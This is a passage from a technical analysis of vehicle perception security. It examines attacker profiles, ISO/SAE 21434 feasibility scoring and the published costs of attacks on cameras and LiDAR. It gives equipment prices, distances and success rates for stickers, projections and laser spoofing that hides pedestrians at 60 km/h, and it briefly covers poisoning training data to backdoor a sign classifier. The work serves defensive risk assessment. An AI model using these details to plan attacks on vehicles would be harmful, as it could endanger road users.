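| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
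| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, leading state groups | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The figures make this the most useful precedent for a cost threshold, although a single scale can group different kinds of attacker together. OC3 covers both a gang of ten and a lone employee who has very little money but already has access to the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND acknowledges that the categories are simplified and invites readers to adapt them to their own attackers.

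Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, sort attackers by access alone. They study attacks on a car's electronic control units, such as reading a secret key out of a chip, and use five profiles:

- A1, the owner, has unlimited time with the car and can buy spare parts.
- A2, a workshop, has authorised access for hours or days.
- A3, an unauthorised third party, has minutes or hours with the victim's vehicle.
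- A4, an analyst, works without a time limit on a unit of the same type from the parts market.
- A5, a remote attacker, already runs code on the vehicle but cannot touch it.

An owner who defeats a speed limiter endangers other people. Analysts easily overlook owners as attackers, though, because the standard is concerned with harm to road users and an owner seems to harm only themselves. In perception, the equivalent might be an owner who tires of the car slowing down for every temporary speed limit and tampers with the camera's view.

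### Three profiles for vehicle perception

A maker could start from RAND's three lowest categories, treat dollars and euros as equal, and add the entries that matter on a road:

| | Vandal | Skilled hobbyist or student group | Funded organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €1,000 | €10,000 and a borrowed laboratory | €1 million |
| Time | A few days | Four people for six months | Ten people for several months |
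| Skills | Can follow instructions and use hand tools | Machine learning and electronics | Also optics, radar and reverse engineering |
| Inside knowledge | None | Published research | Possibly a former employee of the maker |
| Access | Public roads, a rented car | Public roads, a used car of the same model | Public roads, several cars and spare sensors |
| Willingness to be caught | Low, but gives it little thought | Very low | Depends on the aim |
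| Aim | Amusement or annoyance | Curiosity and recognition | Money, pressure or harm |

The student group fits RAND's scale least well. It has the cash budget of OC2, but four people working for six months put in 24 months of labour, which approaches the effort of an OC3 gang. At the €10,000 a month assumed earlier for a specialist, that labour is worth €240,000. If the maker counts only cash, a threshold just over €10,000 is enough to keep the students out. If the maker also counts labour at market rates, the threshold has to exceed €250,000. This case matters because university groups have produced much of the published work on these attacks.

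The funded organisation may need to be split into two adversaries, as the nuclear rules separate sabotage from theft. A gang that wants money will avoid arrest, while a terrorist group may not care about it. A maker could also add a state with RAND's OC4 budget, but hardly anyone would expect a carmaker to defend against a foreign intelligence service by itself.

### Access hardly separates them

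The difficulty of attacking a control unit depends heavily on the attacker's access to the car. A thief who has to remove the unit from someone else's car, alter it and put it back unnoticed has a much harder job than an owner working in their own garage.

For perception, most of that difference disappears, because cars with the same software carry identical networks. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on any unit, as Breier and Hou point out about their analyst with a spare one. The attacker can then use it on a public road without touching the victim's car. Even the vandal can afford to rent a car for this, at perhaps €100 a day.

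Some differences between the profiles remain. An organisation can hire a closed track to test an attack at motorway speed, and it can disguise a laser as roadside equipment to avoid questions. Driverless taxis are harder to study because a fleet operator may not sell them, but a passenger can still ride in one and watch what it does. Extracting the network from the car's computer requires expertise, but no access that the vandal lacks. The profiles differ mostly in money and skill.

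A maker should be wary of any rating that treats an attack as much less feasible because the attacker must be physically present. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 give the lowest feasibility to every attack path that requires physical access to a component, whatever the component's design. They treat physical access as one factor in feasibility, not a reason to dismiss a threat, and add that feasibility needs to be interpreted separately for attacks on sensor signals.

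### Cannot afford it, or would not bother

The cost-threshold claim is about what an adversary can afford. It is easy to slide from there to a different claim, that the adversary would not find the attack worthwhile. For an attacker who thinks like a business, an attack is worthwhile if

> chance of success × gain > cost + chance of being caught × penalty

In a hypothetical example, a gang with €1 million wants to stage a collision with an automated car and claim €15,000 from the insurer. The attack costs €20,000, so the gang can afford it but would lose money unless it can repeat the attack cheaply.

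Existing schemes often mix attackers' capability with their motivation. IEC 62443 grades motivation together with resources. RAND's feasibility scores combine whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Combining them makes sense for someone deciding which defences to buy first, but a low score may mean only that attackers currently have more attractive options.

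Carmakers may prefer to argue that an attack is not worthwhile, because an attacker's gain is often much smaller than their budget, which allows a lower threshold. This argument is reasonable for attackers who want money, but the result still depends on insurance payouts and police work, which can change without any change to the car.

The argument works badly for attackers who want attention, because raising the threshold can raise their reward along with their cost. A student group gains a publication or a conference talk, and attacking a difficult target brings more of both than attacking an easy one. If a maker announces that fooling its cars costs at least €10,000, the announcement makes a €200 attack much more newsworthy.

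Comparing an attacker's gain with the cost and penalty works even worse for people who want to cause harm. Revenge has no market price, so there is no gain in euros to compare with the cost, and the penalty doesn't matter to anyone who expects to die or go to prison. The nuclear regulators allowed for this by specifying attackers who are willing to be killed. Only budget, skills and other limits on ability constrain such an adversary. A maker can still use motive to estimate how often attacks will happen, but should leave it out of the cost threshold.

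### When a cruder act does the same harm

A common-sense objection to cost thresholds is that the exact cost of a perception attack hardly matters if it adds nothing to what an attacker can already do more cheaply. An attacker can take down a stop sign with a spanner instead of computing a sticker that hides it, or cause a crash by dropping a concrete block from a bridge instead of using a laser. People have always been able to do such things, and we do not ask carmakers to prove that human drivers will stop at a junction where a vandal has removed the sign.

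Breier and Hou give this argument a precise form, which they call path dominance. Let C(P) be the set of harmful outcomes that path P can cause, and let **v**(P) be the levels of time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that it requires. Then

> P′ dominates P if C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and **v**(P′) ≤ **v**(P) in every component.

In words, P′ causes at least the same outcomes as P and is no harder on any factor. Analysts need only rank the levels within each factor, so they don't have to agree on how many weeks are worth one laser. Since the easiest path sets the rating for a threat, P cannot raise the risk as long as P′ exists.

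They then ask whether the maker can do anything about the easier path. The dominance is *remediable* if a security control within the system under analysis can remove that path or make it hard enough that it no longer dominates. Otherwise it is *inherent*. Their example of remediable dominance is an open debug port that exposes the same secret key as an elaborate measurement of the chip's power consumption. The maker has to close the port first, and the measurement may then be the easiest way in. Their example of inherent dominance is an attack that forces a control unit to restart repeatedly. Anyone who could do that could also disable the unit by flooding the car's internal network with messages, which the network's design inherently allows.

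A maker can use inherent dominance to set an attack aside, but engineers can use remediable dominance only to decide what to fix first. In the earlier example, the €400 painted board and the €15,000 laser both hide an obstacle. If the board is also no harder for an attacker on the other factors, it dominates the laser. But the maker could retrain the network to detect the obstacle despite the board, so the laser still needs attention.

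The dominance argument fits awkwardly with a cost threshold. If the harm *H* is "a car drives through the junction without stopping", then removing the sign is one way to cause *H*. The cost floor is then at most the price of a spanner, which is too low to meet any useful threshold. A maker therefore has to define *H* as harm caused by a perception error. When the sign is gone, the perception system correctly detects no sign, so removing it no longer counts towards the floor. Dominance then serves as a separate argument for excluding certain attacks from the claim.

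#### A removed stop sign

Removing a sign takes a few minutes, a spanner and no knowledge of the car. Using a computed sticker is harder on nearly every factor, and may be easier only in taking slightly less time at the junction. Removal is also more reliable, because a sticker has to keep the sign hidden from the car throughout its approach. Removing the sign misleads human drivers too, so the immediate danger may be greater.

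Removing a stop sign and putting a sticker on it are attacks of much the same scale, because the attacker has to visit each junction either way. But drivers who know the junction will notice a missing sign, and the road authority will replace it. A sign with a sticker still looks like a stop sign, and a passer-by may take the sticker for graffiti, so it can stay up for weeks and affect every car with the targeted software while other traffic stops as usual. After a crash, investigators find the sign in place and may well conclude that the car failed. That would suit an attacker who wants to damage one particular maker, and removing the sign would not achieve it. ISO/SAE 21434 lets a maker include harm to its own assets in the analysis, as Breier and Hou note, and a maker who does so can't claim that the two attacks have the same consequences.

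The dominance argument is more plausible if we count only the danger to road users, but that danger can be at least partly remedied. A car with a digital map that records the stop sign can stop whether the sign is missing or hidden. A maker who solves the problem of missing permanent signs has therefore mostly solved the problem of hidden ones, and has little need of the dominance argument for them. Temporary signs at roadworks are not on the map, so they remain a problem whether missing or hidden.

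#### An object thrown onto the road

Dropping a block from a bridge takes seconds and no skill, and the result can be as bad as anything a laser could cause. An attacker who wants a single crash and accepts arrest therefore has no reason to use a laser, and no change to the perception system will stop a block from coming through the windscreen. Similarly, someone who only wants to halt a driverless taxi in a city street can step in front of it, and the maker must still make the taxi stop for pedestrians.

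An extortionist wants repeated emergency braking across a fleet with no visible cause, which a thrown block can't produce. One block causes one crash, after which the police close the road and look for whoever threw it. Every further block exposes the thrower to new risk and stays on the road as evidence. A laser that creates phantom obstacles could make one car after another brake hard without leaving anything a witness would notice, and the operator could switch it off whenever a patrol car came past. So however cheap the block is, it doesn't dominate the laser for this attacker.

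A carmaker can narrow that gap without making the attack harder. If each car stores its raw LiDAR data whenever it brakes hard, investigators might find pulses that do not match the scene. An attacker who fears arrest would then have much less reason to prefer a laser to a block.

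## How attack effort is scored

An adversary profile lists what an attacker has, so engineers also need a way to rate what an attack requires before they can compare the two. The car industry's main reference for this is Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which contains three example methods. The standard defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack path. A high rating means that a path takes little effort, and a very low rating means that it takes a great deal, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

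Companies may use another method. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting note in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that the standard only recommends these three, but they add that this alone does not justify departing from them.

### Five factors and a sum

The most detailed of the three is the attack-potential method. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method of the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products. An analyst picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from Annex G:

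| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

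Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item means information about the product, and information that the maker guards more closely earns more points. The window of opportunity describes how easily, and for how long, the attacker can get at the target. Equipment is standard if anyone can readily buy it, specialised if it takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke if it has to be custom-built.

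The sum gives the rating:

| Sum | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

The highest possible sum is 57, so more than half of the range counts as very low. The high band covers 14 points, the medium band six, and the low band five.

Analysts rate the harm separately, from negligible to severe, in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries. They then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the rule for this to the company, but its example matrix gives these values for the two highest impact levels:

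| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risks rated 3 or higher. For an attack that could kill someone, whether the maker has to act therefore often depends on whether the attack's feasibility is rated low or very low.

### Scoring a sticker attack

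Take the first team to devise a sticker that hides stop signs from a production car. Assume that the work takes one expert six months (17 points for time and 6 for expertise), using only public information (0). Assume also that the expert has easy access to a road sign (1) and prints the sticker with standard equipment (0). The sum is

> 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24

The attack's feasibility is low, one point short of very low. A car that runs a stop sign can kill someone, so the impact is severe and the risk value is 3.

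All five levels are assumptions, and another analyst could reasonably disagree with any of them. The next table changes one level at a time and keeps the other four fixed.

| Changed assumption | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Up to a month of work | 11 | High | 5 |
| More than six months of work | 26 | Very low | 2 |
| A proficient attacker | 21 | Low | 3 |
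| Several experts | 26 | Very low | 2 |
| Restricted information about the car | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Unlimited access | 23 | Low | 3 |
| Moderate access | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Specialised equipment | 28 | Very low | 2 |

Five of the eight changes lower the attack's risk value to 2, below the point at which many companies act. The analyst can produce this result just by deciding that the team needs a second specialist, or one document that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Neither requirement would make the sticker much harder to produce.

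The largest jump in the score comes from time. A team that finishes on day 30 scores 11 (high feasibility), while a team that finishes on day 32 scores 24 (low feasibility). Those two days cut the risk value from 5 to 3, and the score then stays the same for the next five months. Analysts cannot predict the length of a research project to within two days, so the rating is close to arbitrary for any attack that takes about a month.

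The time scale also differs between publications. The one that Röttgermann and colleagues print for the same standard gives 1 point for up to a month, 4 for up to six months and 10 for up to three years. On that scale the sticker attack scores 11, which makes its feasibility high. Two suppliers who both cite ISO/SAE 21434 could therefore rate the same attack two levels apart, even under the same assumptions.

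Breier and Hou found similar variation in ratings for attacks on control units. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit skip a security check. For the same control unit, this attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on how much access the attacker has and whether they devise the attack or repeat a published one. Breier and Hou conclude that a feasibility rating is a claim about how well the product resists attack, whether or not anyone has checked it.

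### Whether a roadside sticker counts as physical

The other two methods in Annex G need fewer judgements. The attack-vector method uses only the route by which the attacker reaches the target:

| Attack vector | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| Network | High |
| Adjacent | Medium |
| Local | Low |
| Physical | Very low |

The third method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws:

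> E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Here *V* stands for the attack vector, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and *U* for whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Each takes its value from a fixed set of weights, and a lower weight means a harder attack. An *E* of 1.05 or less counts as very low feasibility.

Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can never score above that limit. The weight for a physical vector is 0.20, and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556, so the highest possible score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556, or 0.91. This method, like the attack-vector table, therefore always gives physical attacks the lowest rating. Reading a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debug port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a specially tested chip.

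Under the attack-vector method, a maker who classes a roadside sticker as a physical attack can give it the lowest feasibility rating without testing it. Classing it as adjacent raises the rating to medium and the risk value for a severe impact from 2 to 4. The CVSS formula is nearly as sensitive to this choice. For a complex attack that needs no privileges and no help from anyone else, it gives an exploitability score of 0.52 if the vector is physical and about 1.62 if it is adjacent.

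CVSS was designed with computers in mind, and its definitions do not make clear whether putting a sticker on a stop sign is a physical or an adjacent attack. In a physical attack, the attacker touches or manipulates the vulnerable component. An adjacent attack arrives over a nearby or shared network, such as Bluetooth. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign touches the sign but never the camera, and the pattern reaches the camera as light from several metres away, without using a network.

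Adjacent is the better fit of the two because the attacker needs no access to the victim's car. The same is true of a roadside laser, which works at a distance, much like a radio transmitter.

But choosing "adjacent" only fixes the rating at a different level. A maker that retrained its network until hardly any sticker worked would get the same medium feasibility rating as a competitor that had done nothing. A maker can't use either method to find out whether attacking its perception system has become more expensive, so of the three only the attack-potential method could support a cost threshold.

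### What a point is worth in money

Annex G contains no prices. The closest thing to a price list comes from smartcards, which laboratories also evaluate with a version of the attack-potential method. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is a guidance document for EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published it as a draft that the European Commission had yet to adopt. It sorts equipment mainly by purchase price, new or refurbished:

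| Purchase price | Equipment rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | PC, high-end graphics card, simple oscilloscope |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end laser workstation, spectrum analyser |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam, atomic force microscope |

ENISA states that these prices are "not the cost of an attack". They apply to each device separately and exclude labour. Price is also not the only criterion, since evaluators may reconsider a bespoke rating if an attacker could rent the machine. The bands are still useful for vehicles because they give analysts a fairly objective way to agree on what "specialised" means, and a vehicle maker could adopt them immediately.

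However, the bands are too wide to separate the attackers who matter most for perception. The vandal with €1,000 and the student group with €10,000 can both buy only standard equipment, so the equipment factor does not distinguish them. If a defence raised the price of the necessary laser from €500 to €9,000, the vandal could no longer afford the attack, but its score would not change.

Adding the factors together also sets an exchange rate between money and time. Annex G gives 9 points for moving from standard equipment to several bespoke items, which means spending more than €400,000 at ENISA's prices. It gives 13 points for moving from one month of work to six. At the €10,000 a month assumed earlier for a specialist, those five extra months cost €50,000. The extra labour therefore adds more to the attack's apparent difficulty than the equipment does, for less than an eighth of the money.

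The smartcard scheme weighs time and equipment differently from Annex G, although both scales derive from ISO/IEC 18045. Its evaluators score an attack once for devising it and once for repeating it, then add the two scores. Time can contribute at most 16 points to the total and equipment at most 15, so the two count about equally. In Annex G the maximums are 19 and 9, so time counts for about twice as much as equipment.

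ENISA's scale also has a "not practical" level, which Annex G lacks. If any one factor is rated "not practical", for instance because the attack would take too long to be useful to anyone, the product counts as highly resistant to that attack regardless of the other factors. This works like comparing each requirement separately with the attacker's profile. In Annex G, a requirement that nobody could meet only adds points to the sum.

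### How researchers have scored camera attacks

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) is the broadest attempt to rate camera attacks in this way. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras and related systems, 38 of which describe an attack, and rated each attack with an adapted version of the attack-potential method. They rated 13 attacks as high risk, 12 as medium and 13 as low.

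Of the 14 attacks that act on the scene in front of the camera, those using stickers, printed images or specially shaped objects were rated low or medium risk. All five high-risk attacks used light. They included projecting an image onto the scene, aiming a laser at a traffic light and blinding the camera. Kühr and colleagues explain that these five attacks needed no knowledge of the target system and worked from a realistic distance, and that two needed only standard equipment and little expertise.

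These ratings depend heavily on how the team adapted the method. The team dropped elapsed time, arguing that most of the attacks exploit hardware properties and that this distorts the factor's meaning. Dropping it lowers an attack's total by up to 19 points, but the team didn't adjust the feasibility bands to match. Attacks therefore look easier than they would under Annex G. Without its 17 points for time, the sticker attack scored earlier would total 7, which rates as high feasibility.

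The team also scored knowledge of the item by the type of attack used in the experiment: 0 for black-box, 5 for grey-box and 11 for white-box, which is the score Annex G gives to strictly confidential information. White-box knowledge raises the sticker attack's score from 7 to 18, which is medium feasibility. If the attack also needs specialised equipment, the score reaches 22, which is low feasibility. Most of the sticker attacks look unlikely in large part because of the white-box assumption.

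That assumption describes how the researchers worked, which may differ from what an attacker on the road would need. A team that studies an open-source network on its own computer has white-box knowledge, but it only had to download the network. If the sticker also works on a production car, the attacker needed no secrets from the maker. If it does not, the attacker may have to buy a car and extract its network, which takes expertise and time but no confidential documents. Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for control units, under which knowledge counts as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information that nobody could recover from a purchased unit. Under this rule, many of the white-box attacks would lose all 11 points.

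The window of opportunity raises a similar problem. Kühr and colleagues score it by the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack, with 0 points for distances up to 100 metres, 1 for under 10 metres and 4 for under 1 metre. Distance is easy to look up and matters for a laser or a loudspeaker, but a team may have tested at 80 centimetres simply because it worked at a desk. For a sticker, the attacker's distance from the car hardly matters, since they can leave before the car arrives.

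The survey is still useful. It shows that analysts can apply one scheme to dozens of very different attacks, and its finding that light-based attacks are dangerous does not depend on the white-box assumption. As a guide to attack effort, however, it mostly reflects the conditions of published experiments.

### Criticism of the scores

Breier and Hou summarise complaints about the attack-potential method from engineers who use it. Greiner and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment according to ISO/SAE 21434*, reported that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. They singled out the window of opportunity, which analysts interpret very differently from one another.

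The sticker attack shows how easily this happens. One analyst may call access unlimited because the team can experiment for months on a car it has bought, which gives a total of 23. Another may call it easy because the attack takes a few minutes at the junction, which gives 24. A third may call it moderate because the right car has to pass in suitable light before someone removes the sticker. That gives 27, and the third analyst's company may close the case.

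In *WOLVES*, Kamtam and colleagues (2025) found that the same factor fails to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. They estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgement. This could suit perception well, because engineers can calculate how long a sign stays in a camera's view at a given speed. Someone would still have to decide what the attacker in the simulation is waiting for.

Other critics doubt that effort can be expressed as one number. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a backdoor attack on a neural network that classifies German road signs. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the network later misreads signs, which is not a physical attack in the sense used here. They altered half of the training images, and accuracy fell from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card,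 and used about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Schröder and Breier found no common measure for steps, seconds and megabytes, so they concluded that the number of steps, the attack time, the computing resources and the extent of the damage have to be listed side by side. Only the first three describe the attacker's effort, and they leave out getting into a carmaker's training data, which would probably be the hardest part in practice. A "step" is also a poor unit, because choosing a backdoor and implementing an optimisation function each count as one. Even so, their conclusion fits the earlier example, where €200 and three months had to be compared with €15,000 and a weekend.

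The choice of levels is also subjective. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) found in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that six of the seven steps in the standard's risk assessment depend on expert opinion. They propose that experts give each result an objectivity index, a number between 0 and 1 that averages their certainty, their impartiality, the amount of peer review and the use of measuring tools. But the experts assign these scores themselves, so overconfidence raises the index.

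Smartcard evaluation has a better safeguard because the laboratory must justify every level it chooses, the developer can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. A carmaker that scores its own product under ISO/SAE 21434 has no outside reviewer to challenge its scores unless it hires one. Outside review would make it harder to choose a level just because it brings the sum to 25, but it would not make the scales more accurate.

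### Ranking risks and pricing attacks

Defenders of the method can fairly reply to much of this criticism that the scores were designed to rank attacks, not to estimate their cost. The scores are ordinal, so 20 points doesn't necessarily mean twice as much effort as 10. Benyahya and colleagues describe the purpose of the assessment as deriving and prioritising risks. In their case study of an automated shuttle's driving computer, a software tool listed 550 threats, which they reduced to 40 scenarios. A team in that position needs to know where to start. If its analysts consistently overrate the expertise that attacks require, every total rises but the order stays much the same.

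Röttgermann and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared the attack-potential method with HEAVENS, an older automotive scheme that scores four factors from 0 to 3 and ignores time. After they matched up the levels, the two schemes agreed on 189 of the 256 possible combinations and never differed by more than one level. The ranking therefore changes little under a fairly drastic change of scale. But for this comparison they calculated elapsed time as half the sum of the other four factors, so the one factor that can move a rating by 13 points on its own did not vary independently.

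With elapsed time back in, the method can get even the order wrong. Compare two hypothetical attacks, both of which use public information and have easy access:

| | Sticker | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five weeks (17) | Three weeks (4) |
| Expertise | One expert (6) | Two experts in different fields (8) |
| Equipment | Office printer (0) | €40,000 laser workstation (4) |
| Access | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
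| Sum | 24, low feasibility | 17, medium feasibility |
| Cost at €10,000 per expert-month | About €12,000 | About €54,000 |

The laser attack needs more people, more skill and far more money than the sticker attack, yet it gets the higher feasibility rating because it takes two weeks less. A manufacturer that followed the scores would address the laser attack first. Using smaller steps in the time scale would largely fix this, and companies are allowed to change the scale because Annex G only gives examples.

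The reply also doesn't help a maker who wants to use the scores for a cost threshold. The maker needs to know whether an attack costs more than a given adversary can spend, which a ranking by difficulty doesn't show. A sum of 24 covers both a sticker that takes five weeks and one that takes six months, or roughly €12,000 and €60,000 of labour. If the maker sets "low" attack feasibility as its goal, the price of an attack could lie anywhere in that range or outside it.

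The sticker attack's rating does little to establish which adversaries can carry it out. The attack takes one expert six months, and the student group in the adversary profiles has four people for that long. The group can therefore carry it out with three people to spare, even though the rating is one point from the lowest on the scale.

The five levels are more useful than their sum. A maker who records "one machine-learning expert, six months, public information, easy access, standard equipment" can check each entry against each profile, and another engineer can see which entry is doubtful. Neither is possible if the maker keeps only the word "low".

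## What published attacks have cost

An analyst who writes "standard equipment" in such a record can sometimes check that entry against a published price, because research teams that attack real sensors occasionally list what they bought. Others say only that their attack is cheap.

*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, by Xu, Han and colleagues, compares prices across 71 papers on attacks against cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. It sorts attack devices into three classes: under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000. Stickers fall into the lowest class. Light projected to deceive a camera and objects shaped or placed to deceive LiDAR cost up to $1,000. Lasers aimed at LiDAR and transmitters aimed at radar cost more than $1,000. The top class has no upper limit, so it would include both a $1,500 laser and a $50,000 one.

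### Stickers and printed signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign recognition of a production car. The team worked for the car-electronics supplier Harman but had no access to the car's network, and could see only which speed limit the car reported. It therefore designed altered speed-limit signs to fool its own networks and relied on the same signs fooling the car's network too.

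The team expected fewer than 5 per cent of its signs to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, it showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and ran the photographs through a second network. About 100 passed, and the team chose its final set from those by hand. On a test track in the Negev desert, with the car travelling at 30 to 70 km/h, around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as a success if the car read the wrong limit or if its sign recognition froze, sometimes for about a minute.

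A printed sign of this kind probably belongs in the under-$100 class, but printing is a small part of the effort. Each candidate took one to four minutes to compute, so 1,500 of them took 25 to 100 hours if the team computed them one at a time. By screening the candidates, Morgulis and colleagues in effect used machine-learning skill and laboratory work to reduce printing costs. An attacker has to print about 20 signs for each one that works at a 5 per cent success rate, but only two or three at 40 per cent.

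In 2020 the security company McAfee got a similar result with almost no preparation. Its researchers stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph and began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera did not produce the same error. The materials for such attacks cost almost nothing, whether or not the attacks work. Most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed.

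### Projected images and lasers aimed at cameras

Also in 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected images of people and road signs, and a Tesla's driver-assistance system reacted to them as if they were real. The attack requires a projector, a suitable surface and very little knowledge of the car's software. It falls within Xu and colleagues' cost class of up to $1,000.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025) point out in *PHANTOM* that projection works only at night. They propose placing a distorted picture on the road surface that looks like a solid object from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. In a driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph (32 to 80 km/h), the picture fooled four object detectors once the car came within about 6 to 10 metres, which is too late for gentle braking. It still worked in simulated rain and darkness, but less well. Shuvo and Hossain describe the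 method as low-cost but tested it only in simulation. In practice, the attacker would also have to spend time on the road putting the picture down, and traffic would wear it away.

Lasers can attack cameras too. Khan and colleagues list laser attacks on traffic sign recognition, including one that uses infrared light. These attacks are hard to price separately because Xu and colleagues group together all light projected at cameras. The low price class is at least plausible, since some of the light attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated needed only standard equipment. Aiming at a camera on a moving car is harder, and the best evidence on what aiming costs comes from work on LiDAR.

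### LiDAR spoofing at road speed

In 2015, Jonathan Petit and colleagues used commodity hardware in a laboratory to blind a camera and make a LiDAR detect objects that were not there. According to Sato and colleagues, the 2015 LiDAR attack worked from one metre away. Other teams reached 5 metres in 2017 and 10 to 15 metres by 2023, but the fastest vehicle anyone had attacked until then was travelling at 5 km/h.

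Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attackers who need to predict the scan, and some also have the pulse fingerprint described earlier. Sato and colleagues note that LiDAR makers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, so any rise in the cost of an attack was a by-product.

#### What tracking and aiming added

To attack a car at 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues had to find its LiDAR from up to 110 metres away and keep a laser on it. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree puts the laser about 1.7 metres off target. Their method found the LiDAR at 20 metres in at least 90 per cent of trials, while the earlier method failed at 10 metres.

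The parts cost $2,300. About $1,100 went on the laser and its electronics and $700 on finding and following the car, so being able to hit a moving target raised the cost of the parts by less than half. The team also used $11,400 of bench equipment, bringing the total to $13,700. That equipment included a $6,700 signal generator, which the team chose because it made many settings easy to try. The team estimates that a $400 device could replace it after some engineering work, which would cut the total to about $7,400. An attacker who already owned a laptop would save another $1,700.

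The experiment took place on a private road. The device stood two metres from the lane, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane, ten metres from the device. A human driver approached in a car with a LiDAR on its roof, making four runs at each of six speeds. Against a LiDAR without a fingerprint, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely. At 60 km/h, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian, and every time from 30 to 70 metres. The braking distance at that speed is 20 metres, not counting reaction time.

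A slightly cheaper device would have done much worse. The system used two lasers, and removing one would save about $540 at the team's listed prices. With one laser and the same size of lens, the share of the pedestrian's LiDAR points that disappeared at 20 to 30 metres fell from 97 to 63 per cent. Sato and colleagues found that about 95 per cent have to disappear before the software reliably misses the pedestrian, so an attacker with $1,800 could not rely on the one-laser version at that distance.

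#### What the attack on fingerprinting achieved

The new attack was tested on stationary LiDARs with a fingerprint. Indoors, from two metres away, it removed 96 to 100 per cent of the points in the targeted area on two models, whereas the older attack removed at most 20 per cent. Outdoors, it hid a car parked 12 metres from one of those LiDARs 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds. A third model's fingerprint was so weak that the older attack was enough.

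At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances of 40 to 70 metres and 87 per cent of the time at 30 to 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light.

The team's own control runs suggest that the attack achieved even less at close range. Without the laser, the software detected the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres only 49 per cent of the time, about as often as with it. At 40 to 50 metres, the laser raised the miss rate from 30 to 100 per cent. A car travelling at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has about 0.6 seconds to react before it must brake, which may be enough for a computer. The team has therefore shown that it can delay detection on the road against the fingerprint, but not that it can prevent detection until a collision is unavoidable.

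None of the 60 km/h tests used a car under software control. In the Autoware tests, the vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h and, in a separate run at 15 km/h, stopped for a wall that did not exist. Both tests used a LiDAR with a predictable scan, and the facilities limited the speed. The high-speed results make a serious crash plausible, but the $2,300 device has not yet caused one in a car under software control.

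The work also took more skill than you would guess from the parts list. The nine authors, from two universities, combined optics, electronics and machine learning, and several had already published LiDAR attacks.

#### LiDAR attacks since then

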